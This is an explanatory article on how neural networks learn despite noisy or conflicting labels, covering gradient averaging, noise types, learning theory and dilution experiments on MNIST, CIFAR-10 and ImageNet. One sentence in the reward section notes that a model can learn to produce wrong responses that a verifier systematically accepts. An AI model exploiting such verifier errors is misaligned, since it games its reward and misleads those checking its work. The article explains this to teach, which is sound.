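# Learning from noisy labels: why neural networks tolerate conflicting or inconsistent feedback

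## What noisy labels are and how a network learns from them

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets them using examples. In supervised learning, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, the answer the network is trained to give. Label noise refers to errors in these labels, and the noise rate is the share of labels that are wrong.

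Such errors are common. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) reports that roughly 5% of labels in real-world datasets are wrong, with mistakes even in standard benchmarks such as ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, cites a range of 8.0% to 38.5%. The two figures probably describe different datasets, with the higher one coming from cheaper, less carefully checked data. Networks often still learn the right answers from such data, but how well they do so depends at least as much on the kind of error as on the amount.

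### One small classifier

Suppose a wildlife project trains a network to sort photographs from automatic cameras into three classes: zebra, striped hyena and aardwolf (a small striped relative of the hyenas that eats termites). The network takes in the pixel values and outputs three scores, which a function called softmax turns into probabilities that sum to one. Early in training, the probabilities for one photograph of an aardwolf might be 0.2 for zebra, 0.5 for hyena and 0.3 for aardwolf.

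The loss measures how badly the probabilities fit the label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability on the labelled class. If the label is "aardwolf", the loss here is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20, and it would fall to zero if that probability rose to 1. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter rises, and training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Kim (2026), in *ML Refresher / Softmax Regression*, shows that the gradient with respect to the three scores is the probabilities minus the label, where the label counts as 1 for its own class and 0 for the rest.

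| Label on the aardwolf photograph | Gradient at the scores (zebra, hyena, aardwolf) | Effect of the step |
|---|---|---|
| aardwolf (correct) | 0.2, 0.5, −0.7 | raises the aardwolf score, lowers the other two |
| striped hyena | 0.2, −0.5, 0.3 | raises the hyena score, lowers the other two |
| zebra | −0.8, 0.5, 0.3 | raises the zebra score, lowers the other two |

The calculation is the same whether a label is true or false. The absurd label, "zebra", produces the largest gradient, because the gradient grows with the gap between the predicted probability and the label.

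Each wrong label does limited damage because its push on the parameters is small and is averaged with others. The learning rate, a multiplier that the engineer chooses, scales each step. Training normally averages the gradients over a batch of examples and then moves the parameters once. A full pass through the training set is an epoch. In the example in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, 1,000 examples in batches of 50 make 20 steps per epoch. At a noise rate of 20%, each of those batches would hold about ten wrong labels, whose pushes largely cancel if they point in unrelated directions. Over many epochs, though, training repeats the same wrong labels, and a large network can memorise them, which means it fits the labels of individual examples without learning a rule that carries over to new ones.

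Kim's classifier has a single layer of parameters and misclassifies fewer than 8% of handwritten digits after a couple of seconds of training. Deep networks have many layers, but the training step is the same.

### Careless raters and mistaken raters

Suppose nine people label the same set of animal photographs. Three know the animals and pay attention. Three are careless and sometimes click without looking. The last three wrongly believe that aardwolves have plain coats, so they label an aardwolf "striped hyena" when its stripes show, but get it right when it faces the camera, hiding its flank.

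A click without looking is uniform noise: the corrupted label is a random draw from all classes, each with equal chance. With three classes, one blind click in three is correct by luck, so the noise rate is lower than the rate of blind clicks. (Song and colleagues keep the books differently. They start from the noise rate τ and divide it equally among the c − 1 wrong classes, which describes the same pattern.)

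Suppose instead that the buttons for "aardwolf" and "striped hyena" are side by side, and annotators sometimes press the wrong one. They then mislabel aardwolves as hyenas fairly often, but almost never as zebras. This is class-dependent noise, in which the probability of each label depends on the animal's true class but not on the particular photograph. A table of probabilities called the noise transition matrix describes it completely. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that an animal of class i receives label j.

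The raters who think aardwolves have plain coats are more likely to mislabel some aardwolf photographs than others, so no single table can describe their errors. This is input-dependent noise, meaning that the chance or direction of an error depends on features of the particular input. Statisticians call the three patterns noise completely at random, at random, and not at random, and *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) uses these terms. Most theory and many experiments assume one of the two simpler patterns. But *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) found input-dependent errors when workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, were paid to label a standard set of images.

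The distinction between random and systematic errors matters most for what follows. Given the correct answer, a random error is independent of everything else about the input and the response. A systematic error follows from a property of the input or the response, so it recurs whenever that property does. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same words to distinguish errors in automatic grading. The slipping finger causes random errors, even though they are lopsided, because every aardwolf is equally likely to be mislabeled. The belief in plain coats causes systematic ones. Blur is harder to classify because it makes an error more likely without determining which wrong label is chosen. Both groups of bad raters could have the same noise rate, so a project that measured only the rate could not tell them apart.

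Snapshot Serengeti showed 1.5 million camera images from Tanzania to more than 28,000 untrained volunteers and gave each image the label with the most votes. *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2016) compared the results with experts' labels. A single volunteer was right about 85% of the time. Five votes raised accuracy to about 90% and ten to 95%. Beyond twenty votes, it levelled off near 98%, above the 96.6% accuracy of an individual expert. Accuracy rose with the number of votes roughly as it should when people make errors independently.

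However, accuracy varied widely by species. A final vote of "giraffe" was always right, while "jackal" was right 70% of the time and "aardwolf" only half the time. Accuracy for civets, genets and striped hyenas stayed low even after 30 votes. Swanson and colleagues point out that volunteers get little practice identifying rare animals and are especially eager to report them. They did not test either cause, but both would lead many volunteers to make the same mistake, which extra votes do little to correct.

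### Three sources of disagreement

A photograph can receive two different labels without anyone having made a mistake. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) reserve the word "error" for labels that people give for invalid reasons, such as sloppiness, a misread instruction or a fault in the interface. Better training and clearer guidelines reduce these errors, but they do much less to reduce disagreement from the other two sources.

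Some inputs are ambiguous. In 0.8% of the Serengeti images, the experts agreed that nobody could identify the species. The website had no "impossible" button, because testers had overused an "I don't know" option, so every vote on these images counted as wrong. These images accounted for 36% of the project's overall error. Text can be ambiguous too. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where the grammar allows either the bird or the cage to be the one that talks.

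People may also disagree because they want different things. Volunteers who counted the animals in a photograph tended to split into two groups when some animals were near and others far away. Neither group had miscounted; presumably some volunteers counted only the animals in the foreground. Such disagreement is normal when the question is a matter of taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes raters who compared two answers to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other 53, and which was better depended on how much the rater wanted to read.

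Chew and colleagues turn these distinctions into a model. They split the error in a label into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the rater, and passing lapses such as fatigue. For subjective tasks, they add a term that gives each rater a personal correct answer, which may differ from the shared one. They fitted the model to 500 pairs of sentences, where four raters judged whether one sentence followed from the other. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous pairs as for other pairs. That figure should be discounted somewhat because the researchers used the raters' answers to identify which pairs were ambiguous. Stable differences between raters and lapses by individual raters remained after the researchers accounted for ambiguity.

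Careless mistakes, unclear photographs and differences in taste all look the same in the training data, as one input with conflicting labels, but the right outcome differs for each. When someone labels carelessly, there is a correct answer to recover. When a photograph is too unclear to identify, the best output is a spread of probabilities. When people differ in taste, the majority's answer is wrong for the minority.

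### Adding wrong labels and replacing right ones

A dataset can end up with half its labels random in two ways. Starting with 1,000 correctly labelled photographs, someone could replace 500 of the labels with random ones, which adds noise and also removes information, because only 500 good examples remain. Or they could keep the original 1,000 and add another 1,000 with random labels, which gives the same proportion of random labels without losing any correct ones.

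Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, separated the effect of losing correct examples from the effect of adding noisy ones, which earlier experiments had mixed, and found that losing correct examples harms learning more. They measure the added noise by a dilution ratio, α, the number of randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one. With m classes, the expected share of correct labels is (1 + α/m)/(1 + α), including random labels that happen to be right. For ten classes and α = 100, about 11 of every 101 labels are correct, compared with 10.1 if all were random. Claims that networks tolerate very high noise rates usually rest on experiments that add noisy labels without removing correct ones. If the total number of labels is fixed and a tenth of them are corrupted, the network also loses correct examples, which is more harmful.

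### From coin flips to human feedback

The theory predates today's neural networks. In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a standard for learning from examples, which is that the learner should, with high probability, find a rule that is nearly right. The simplest way to meet this standard is to pick any rule that agrees with every example, but a single wrong label can mean that no such rule exists. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out what to do instead. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, credits them with the first study of random label noise in learning theory.

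Their illustration is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from travellers whom the service has searched. Now and then a search misses the goods, or catches an innocent person in whose bag someone else has hidden contraband. In the model, each label flips independently with a fixed probability η below one half. The remedy is to choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. The correct rule disagrees only where a label has flipped, a share η of the time. A rule that is wrong about a share d of travellers disagrees when it is wrong and the label is right, or the reverse:

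d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

Since the noise rate η is below one half, a wrong rule is expected to disagree with more of the labels than the correct rule does. With 30% of labels flipped, a rule that is wrong about one traveller in ten disagrees with 34% of the labels and the correct rule with 30%, so the difference will show up with enough examples. The number of examples the proof requires grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², so it is sixteen times as large at a noise rate of 45% as at 30%. At a noise rate of one half, the labels carry no information about the correct rule.

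These results assume that labels are flipped at random. Valiant had also considered malicious errors, which an adversary chooses to do the most harm. Angluin and Laird report a 1987 result by Kearns and Li that, for a very wide class of problems, no method can succeed once the rate of malicious errors reaches the error rate one is willing to accept in the final rule. An official who wants to be wrong about at most 5% of travellers can therefore tolerate nearly half the labels being false if the errors are random, but fewer than 5% if an adversary chooses them.

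Practical interest in noisy labels grew as researchers needed more data. Expert labels are expensive, so researchers turned to crowdworkers and to the text around images on the web. Language models have since brought a new kind of label, the preference label, which is a rater's judgment that one of two responses is better. Developers commonly use many of these judgments to fit a reward model, which gives each response a score r and predicts that a rater will choose A over B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

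In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, each response earns a number called a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded responses more likely. The reward can come from a reward model or, for tasks such as mathematics and programming, from a verifier, which is a program or model that decides whether a response earns reward. Verifiers also make mistakes, either rewarding a wrong response (a false positive) or failing to reward a correct one (a false negative). Youden's index J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, accounts for both kinds of error. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, a coin toss has a J of 0, and a verifier with a negative J is misleading.

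The set of photographs stays fixed during training, but a model trained on rewards changes its responses, and the verifier's errors change with them. If the verifier systematically accepts a certain kind of wrong response (a false positive), the model can learn to produce it.

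## How wrong labels cancel out over many small steps

The gradient from the previous section is p − y, where p is the list of predicted probabilities and y is the label. A wrong label changes only y, so we first work out the average of y over all the labels that a photograph of a given kind might receive.

### The average gradient

Suppose someone redraws a share η of the labels at random from all m classes and leaves the others correct. (In Angluin and Laird's model, η was the share of labels that were wrong. Here it includes redrawn labels that happen to be right, so the noise rate is lower, at η(m − 1)/m.) If y is the correct label, the average label is (1 − η)y + ηu, where u is the uniform distribution, with 1/m for every class. Subtracting this from p gives the expected gradient, which splits into two parts:

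p − (1 − η)y − ηu = (1 − η)(p − y) + η(p − u)

The first part is the gradient from correct labels, multiplied by 1 − η. The second part pulls the predictions towards equal probabilities for all classes.

At the start of training, a network typically gives every class about the same probability. If p equals u exactly, the second part is zero and the expected gradient is 1 − η times the clean gradient. The table shows this for photographs of aardwolves when η is 0.3.

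| Label | Share of labels | Gradient at the scores (zebra, hyena, aardwolf) |
|---|---|---|
| aardwolf (correct) | 80% | 0.33, 0.33, −0.67 |
| striped hyena | 10% | 0.33, −0.67, 0.33 |
| zebra | 10% | −0.67, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Weighted average | 100% | 0.23, 0.23, −0.47 |

The average gradient is 70% as large as the gradient from a correct label and points in the same direction. The redrawn labels, a tenth of the total for each animal, contribute nothing to it because each "zebra" among them raises the zebra score by as much as one "hyena" and one "aardwolf" together lower it. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) splits the loss in the same way and describes cross-entropy as "locally symmetric" wherever all the scores are equal.

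As the predictions move away from u, the cancellation becomes incomplete. The expected gradient reaches zero when p = (1 − η)y + ηu, which in the example means 80% for aardwolf and 10% each for the other two. If the network gave zebra only 5%, the average step would raise the zebra score, even though no zebra is in the picture. The noise therefore limits how confident the network becomes. The correct class still comes first, because it ends up with 1 − η + η/m and every other class with η/m. The lead is 1 − η, which is positive for every η below 1. Accuracy depends only on the top class, so noise can distort the probabilities without reducing accuracy.

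This also holds for ambiguous photographs. If a blurry picture really has a 60% chance of being an aardwolf and a 40% chance of being a hyena, the same noise changes these figures to 52% and 38%, with 10% for zebra, but leaves their order unchanged.

Some engineers create this pull on purpose through label smoothing, which replaces each label with a mixture of the label and the uniform distribution to discourage overconfident predictions. *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (2020) points out that random label flipping produces the same expected labels. Rolnick and colleagues explained their results by saying that, in large batches, more noise shrinks the true gradient without changing its direction. Strictly, that holds only while the predictions are uniform. Later the direction also changes, towards lower confidence rather than a different answer.

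### What small steps contribute

Each step follows the average gradient over a small batch, which differs from the expected gradient because the batch may contain too many zebras by chance. Let λ be the learning rate, B the batch size, N the number of steps, g the expected gradient for some parameter, and σ the standard deviation of that gradient from one example to the next. As long as the predictions change little, N steps move the parameter by λNg on average.

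The random part grows more slowly. A batch average is typically off by σ/√B, which shifts one step by λσ/√B. Independent shifts partly offset each other, so after N steps they add up to √N times one shift and not N times. Now fix the total distance T = λN, so that a smaller learning rate means more steps. Substituting N = T/λ gives

average movement = Tg

random movement = σ√(Tλ/B)

If the learning rate times the number of steps is held fixed, the average movement does not depend on the size of the steps, while the random movement is proportional to √(λ/B), where λ is the learning rate and B is the batch size. For example, 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and 10,000 steps at 0.001 produce the same average movement, but the random movement is ten times smaller in the second run because its steps are 100 times smaller. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and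 Kahn, 2026) gives the same √(λ/B) factor in a review of the continuous equations that approximate this kind of training. *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) covers learning rates that change during training, where multiplying a step by some factor multiplies its expected movement by that factor and its variance by the factor squared.

Small steps reduce the effect of noise only because they spread the same distance over more labels. The ratio of average movement to random movement is (g/σ)√(NB), where NB is the number of labels the network has seen. With batches of 50, the first run uses 5,000 labels and the second uses 500,000. If the second run stopped after 5,000 labels, its average and random movement would both be a hundredth of the first run's, so it would be no more reliable. A batch 100 times larger, at the original learning rate, would work as well as the smaller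 steps.

Small steps keep the predictions nearly constant from one label to the next, so contradictory labels act on almost the same network and can offset each other. After a large step on a wrong label, the next gradients are computed at a different point and may not reverse its effect. Even with perfect labels, training near the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss diverges once the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature.

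Training can also have too little randomness. Lavie and colleagues note that, beyond a certain batch size, larger batches hardly reduce the number of steps needed, and that performance on new data can get worse when the gradients become too smooth, unless something else compensates. So the best setting for noisy labels is probably not the smallest possible step or the largest possible batch.

### How many labels it takes

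The extreme case from the previous section has ten classes and a dilution ratio α of 100, so the redrawn share η is α/(1 + α), or 99%. The correct label appears 11 times in 101, or 10.9% of the time, and each wrong label appears 10 times in 101, or 9.9%. The correct label therefore leads each wrong one by 1/(1 + α), slightly under one percentage point.

How many labels does it take to detect such a lead? Compare the correct label with one particular rival, say "aardwolf" with "zebra". Each new label adds one to the lead if it says "aardwolf", subtracts one if it says "zebra", and otherwise leaves it alone. The variance of this change is 0.109 + 0.099 minus the square of the average lead, or about 0.208, and so its standard deviation is 0.456. After n labels the expected lead is n/101, with a standard error of 0.456√n. The lead reaches two standard errors when

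n/101 = 2 × 0.456√n, which gives n ≈ 8,500

At that point, about 926 labels are "aardwolf" and 842 are "zebra". The lead of 84 is twice its standard error of 42. A lead of two standard errors gives the correct label a 98% chance of outnumbering any one wrong label, but there are nine wrong labels, and the chance that at least one of them outnumbers the correct label could be as high as 20%. With about 19,000 labels, the lead is three standard errors, and that chance falls to about 1% at most.

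The same calculation works for any dilution ratio α. If s is the standard deviation for one label, the lead reaches two standard errors after n = 4s²(1 + α)² labels. When α is large, s² is close to 2/m, so the total number of labels needed grows as (1 + α)². One in every 1 + α labels is deliberately correct, so the number of correct labels needed grows roughly as 1 + α.

| Dilution ratio α | Share of correct labels | Lead over each wrong label | Total labels needed | Deliberately correct labels among them |
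|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.2% | 9.1 points | 128 | 12 |
| 50 | 11.8% | 2.0 points | 2,240 | 44 |
| 100 | 10.9% | 1.0 point | 8,480 | 84 |
| 200 | 10.4% | 0.5 points | 32,960 | 164 |

Angluin and Laird's requirement for two classes follows the same law. It grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the share of labels flipped. Flipping that share has the same effect as redrawing twice as many labels at random, so their 1 − 2η equals 1/(1 + α) here.

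The table gives the number of labels needed for one group of inputs that the network treats alike, but real networks need many more. For a classifier of ten handwritten digits, the table implies about 440 correct labels at α = 50, whereas Rolnick and colleagues needed about 10,000 for 90% accuracy. Their number did, however, grow only slightly faster than linearly with α. The gap is expected because a network must also learn from the same labels to treat all handwritten sevens alike.

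### What the argument assumes

The square-root rule requires independent errors. With many labels, even a slight tendency to make the same mistakes can matter more than frequent careless ones. Suppose many volunteers learned their animals from the same poor field guide, so that the errors in any two labels have a correlation of 0.01. The variance of an average over n labels is then 1 + 0.01(n − 1) times what it would be with independent errors. That makes 8,500 labels only as informative as about 99 independent ones, and adding more labels could never raise this above 100.

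In the calculation, every label is also a new draw, but real training reuses the same labels many times. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) analyses training that keeps adding fresh random noise to the labels, and finds that memorisation stops growing while the network continues to learn the shared pattern. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) shows that with a fixed set of wrong labels, a network first learns the shared pattern and later fits some of the wrong labels too.

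Labels on different photographs can cancel only if those photographs share parameters. A program that stores a separate answer for each photograph would just repeat the labels it was given. With one label per photograph at α = 100, it would be right 10.9% of the time, however many photographs it stored. A network does better because a parameter that responds to striped flanks affects the predictions for every aardwolf seen from the side, so thousands of labels adjust it. But a mistake that affects all striped flanks also accumulates in that parameter.

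Finally, the correct label has to be the most common one. Uniform redrawing guarantees this, but other kinds of noise may not. Of the nine volunteers in the previous section, three believed that aardwolves have plain coats. If the other six always answered correctly, the network would learn to give "hyena" a probability of about one-third for an aardwolf with visible stripes, and would still classify the animal correctly. If six of the nine held the mistaken belief, the network would answer "hyena", and more labels from the same people would only make that answer more certain. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) calls noise "class-preserving" if it leaves the most probable label unchanged for every input, and proves that this is the weakest condition under which the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the correct ones.

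When an input is ambiguous, even a few labeling errors can change which label is most common. Suppose a blurry photograph has a 52% chance of showing an aardwolf and a 48% chance of showing a hyena, and annotators mislabel one aardwolf in ten as a hyena but never the reverse. Only 46.8% of the labels for such photographs will then be "aardwolf", so the network will predict "hyena" even though an aardwolf is more likely.

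### Proofs for uniform noise

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain networks reach the lowest possible error rate as the number of examples grows, if the noise is uniform and its rate is below (m − 1)/m, where m is the number of classes. For ten classes, the limit is 90%. An earlier proof, for networks with one hidden layer trained with early stopping, allowed class-dependent noise but only covered noise rates up to 1/(4(m − 1)), which is under 3% for ten classes.

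Uniform noise turns a true probability q into (1 − η)q + η/m. This increases with q, so the classes stay in the same order, and a network that learns the noisy probabilities correctly will choose the right class. The hard part of the proof is showing that a network does learn those probabilities, and for this Priebe and colleagues rely on earlier theorems. These cover fully connected and convolutional networks (the usual kind for images) with fewer parameters than examples. They also cover some networks with more parameters than examples, but only with a suitable starting point, step size and number of steps. The result therefore does not apply to every large network trained for any length of time. It also doesn't give the number of examples needed to make the error small.

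Noise does more harm when it flips one class's labels more often than the other's. Priebe and colleagues quote a 1992 formula for two classes whose labels are flipped at rates a and b, both below one half. Ignoring the noise can multiply the lowest possible error rate by 1 + 2|a − b|/(1 − 2 max(a, b)). If both flip rates are 30%, the factor is 1 and the noise does no lasting harm. If one is 10% and the other 30%, the factor is 2, even though fewer labels are wrong.

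Two years later, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) proved a stronger result in *Label Noise*. It depends on κ, the share of the most probable class's lead that survives the noise. For uniform redrawing, κ is 1 − η, or 1/(1 + α). They prove that ignoring the noise and choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest of the n noisy labels leaves an excess error of roughly (1/κ)√(1/n), apart from a factor for how varied the candidate rules are. They also prove that no method can do much better on the hardest problems with the same κ. The number of labels needed to keep the excess error constant therefore grows as (1 + α)², as in the calculation above, and in general no algorithm can avoid this.

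Zhu and colleagues also identify which kinds of noise are harmless. When the inputs are unambiguous, noise is harmless as long as the correct label is the most common one for every input. For noise to be harmless on any data, including ambiguous photographs, the wrong labels must be equally likely for each input. Earlier work had shown that this kind of noise is harmless, and Zhu and colleagues show that no other kind is harmless in every case.

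These proofs may seem to conflict with the common claim that cross-entropy is not robust. Jana and Ghosh (2026), in *rSDNet*, for example, call it "highly vulnerable" to contaminated data, because networks trained with it tend to memorise mislabelled examples. Part of the disagreement goes back to Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), who proved in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* that a loss tolerates uniform noise if it is symmetric, meaning that its values for all the possible labels of an input always add up to the same total. With such a loss, the redrawn labels cancel throughout training, not only at the start. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, and several later papers concluded that it could not be robust. Novello and Tonello (2025), in *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization*, show that symmetry is sufficient but not necessary,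 and that cross-entropy tolerates uniform noise up to the same limit of (m − 1)/m.

A drawback of symmetric losses is that a network can learn poorly with them, even from clean labels. The best-known one, the mean absolute error, is 1 minus the probability the network gives the labelled class. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by that probability, so with 100 classes it starts out 100 times smaller. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, Lemire Paquin and colleagues measured 17% accuracy with this loss and 77% with cross-entropy when all the labels were clean.

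Critics of cross-entropy still have a point in practice, because the proofs assume unlimited data or a well-chosen rule. In the same experiments, cross-entropy's accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, fell from 93% with clean labels to 33% at a noise rate of 80%, even though the theoretical limit on the noise rate is 90%. The network went through the same labels 120 times, so it had ample opportunity to memorise them.

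Zhu and colleagues got much closer to the theory by giving the network less to learn from the noisy labels. They took a network already trained on unlabelled images and used the noisy labels only to fit a single layer on top of it. The network reached 95.7% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images using labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, 40% of which were wrong. The workers' errors were not uniform, so the strictest guarantee does not apply. But the researchers estimate that the errors changed the most probable label for at most about 4% of the images, which would explain why so many wrong labels reduced accuracy so little.

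## Experiments in which networks recover the majority answer

In 2017, Rolnick and colleagues tested how many random labels they could add to a training set before image classifiers stopped learning. They used MNIST (small images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For every correctly labelled image, they added α copies of it with random labels, so at α = 100 each image appeared 101 times.

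| Images | Classes | α | Correct labels | Each wrong label | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | over 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | over 85% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | over 70% (correct class among the top five guesses) |

The MNIST result is impressive because the labels on any single digit carry almost no information about it. Among a digit's 101 labels, the correct one appears about 11 times on average and each wrong one about 10 times, but each count typically varies by three either way. As a result, the correct label is the most common one for only about one digit in six. The network correctly classified nine in ten digits it had never seen, because it pooled the labels of all the digits that look alike.

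ImageNet has the lowest α in the table, but its labels are in one respect the easiest to learn from, because the random labels are spread across 1,000 classes and the correct label is about 200 times as common as any particular wrong one. Its lower accuracy probably reflects the difficulty of the photographs more than the noise.

The exact figures may be hard to reproduce. In June 2024 the blog ecntu published a partial reproduction on MNIST. Its author found no code for the original study and had to guess the layer sizes. The trends were the same, but at α = 50 most of the blog's networks scored below 60%, while the original ones scored in the high 80s. Part of the gap may come from a bug in the blog's code, where a reversed comparison stops it from keeping the best version of each network.

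### Network size, batch size and learning rate

Larger networks tolerated more noise. On MNIST, a network with four convolutional layers did better than a single-layer classifier or small fully connected networks. A larger network can memorise more wrong labels, but no network can fit 101 conflicting labels on the same digit, so the experiment's design limited the damage from memorisation. Most real datasets have one label per image, and a large network can fit all of those, including the wrong ones.

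Rolnick and colleagues also varied the batch size and learning rate. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with batches of 32 to 256 images, and larger batches gave better accuracy at the same noise level. On CIFAR-10, the best learning rate for clean labels was 1, but training at that rate became unstable once they added noise, and lower rates worked better. Both results fit the earlier calculation, in which larger batches and lower learning rates reduce the random movement of the parameters.

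The researchers' explanation is that noise reduces the "effective batch size". At α = 100, a batch of 128 images contains, on average, just over one label that they deliberately made correct. The other 127 or so are random, and their effects mostly cancel.

They then simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the random labels in the loss with their exact average, and accuracy no longer fell as α rose. This supports the claim that the average gradient favours the right class at any noise level, but it doesn't show that a very large batch would make a real network immune to label noise. Replacing the labels with their average also removes chance imbalances in a finite training set that a larger batch would leave in place, such as a digit with fifteen "3" labels and only eight correct ones.

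### When one wrong label is especially common

People who misread a handwritten 4 are more likely to call it a 9 than a 0. To imitate this, Rolnick and colleagues fixed α at 20 on MNIST and made some wrong labels more common than others. With uniform noise at that α, 14.3% of labels are correct and each wrong label makes up 9.5%. A parameter δ sets how common the most common wrong label is, from uniform noise at δ = 0 to a tie with the correct label at δ = 1. In different versions of the experiment, this wrong label was the digit most easily confused with the true one, the digit least easily confused with it, or a random choice.

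Across most of the range of δ, accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise, and it fell only when δ was close to 1. The counting argument predicts this, since any lead is enough to recover the majority answer if there are enough labels.

The experiment stopped at the tie. Rolnick and colleagues never made the correct label less common than a wrong one, so their results do not show that a network can learn the right answer when most of the feedback agrees on a wrong one. (*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk, cites the α = 20 result and includes the condition that the correct label must stay slightly ahead.)

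The noise rate at which this happens depends on how the errors are distributed across classes. For ten classes, the limit is 90% if the noise is uniform, as in the proofs above, but *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen and Singh, 2022) puts it as low as 50% for class-dependent noise. The limit is 50% when all the errors for one class go to a single other class, because at that rate the wrong label is as common as the correct one. The networks trained on MNIST at α = 100 still learned with 89% of the labels wrong because the errors were spread over nine digits.

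Errors concentrated on one wrong label can also reduce accuracy long before that label is as common as the correct one. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a text classifier to make choices such as which department should handle a support ticket. The classifier reached 86.9% accuracy after training on 2,818 examples, all written by a language model. Replacing labels with random wrong ones had no detectable effect on accuracy at a noise rate of 10%, but lowered it by 3.4 points at 20% and 8.7 points at 40%. When the wrong label was always the option that the classifier already tended to confuse with the right one, accuracy fell by 7.4 points at a noise rate of 20%, even though correct labels still outnumbered wrong ones by four to one.

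These are single runs, and Khan and Misri picked the confusable options using the test examples, which could exaggerate the difference. But the result is plausible because support tickets can be ambiguous, and a small bias is enough to decide where a ticket goes when it could fit either of two departments. Handwritten digits are rarely ambiguous, which may be why the same kind of noise hardly mattered on MNIST.

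The same study also complicates the earlier finding that losing correct examples does more harm than adding wrong ones. The classifier reached 84.8% with half the examples and no added noise, but only 78.2% with all the examples and 40% of the labels wrong, even though the larger set had more correct labels (about 1,690 versus 1,413). Wrong labels did more damage here, perhaps because a dataset this small gives errors less chance to cancel.

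### How many correct labels the networks needed

Rolnick and colleagues also trained on smaller subsets of MNIST to measure how much correct data each noise level requires. To reach 90% accuracy, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels at α = 10 and about 10,000 at α = 50. Networks learned little until the number of correct labels passed a critical threshold, after which accuracy soon levelled off.

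The counting argument in the previous section predicts that this number should grow in proportion to 1 + α. Rolnick and colleagues report growth slightly faster than linear in α, and their figures for α = 10 and α = 50 allow a rough comparison. Between these values, 1 + α rises from 11 to 51, a factor of 4.6, so 2,000 correct labels should become about 9,300. The observed figure is about 10,000, or 8% higher. The total number of labels, including the random ones, rose from 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of 23 compared with a predicted 21.5.

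Two rounded numbers aren't enough to establish this rule, and the result at α = 100 fits it less well. Under the rule, about 18,400 correct labels should be enough for 90% accuracy at that noise level. MNIST has 60,000 training images, more than three times that number, but the best network only reached 91%. Accuracy may have levelled off just above 90%, or the number of correct labels needed may grow faster than 1 + α when the noise is extreme.

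### Chess models that outplay the people they imitate

The MNIST network at α = 100 scored well because accuracy depends only on the most probable class. If the network matched the label frequencies, it gave the correct digit a probability of only about 11%. If it had sampled its answers from those probabilities, it would have been wrong about nine times in ten.

In models that generate text or game moves, a setting called temperature controls how the model chooses its output. At temperature 1, the model picks each output with the probability it assigns to it. Near temperature 0, it almost always picks the most probable one. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used this setting to test whether a model can outplay the people whose games it imitates.

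Researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next move in games from the chess site Lichess. Each model had 50 million parameters and was given only the written moves, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. To rate each model, the researchers had it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three reduced levels of strength.

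At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about three-quarters of the points, so even the second model's gain of roughly 200 points is substantial. At temperature 1, neither model surpassed the players it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues prove that this must happen in an idealised version of the problem, where every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. A model that reproduces this mixture performs at the players' average, which cannot exceed the performance of the best player.

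Choosing the most probable move works like a vote. A weak player often plays sensibly until one blunder, and different players blunder in different ways, so a good move can get more votes than any single mistake. Zhang and colleagues examined 100 games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. It raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per position on average, and much of that gain came from a small number of positions.

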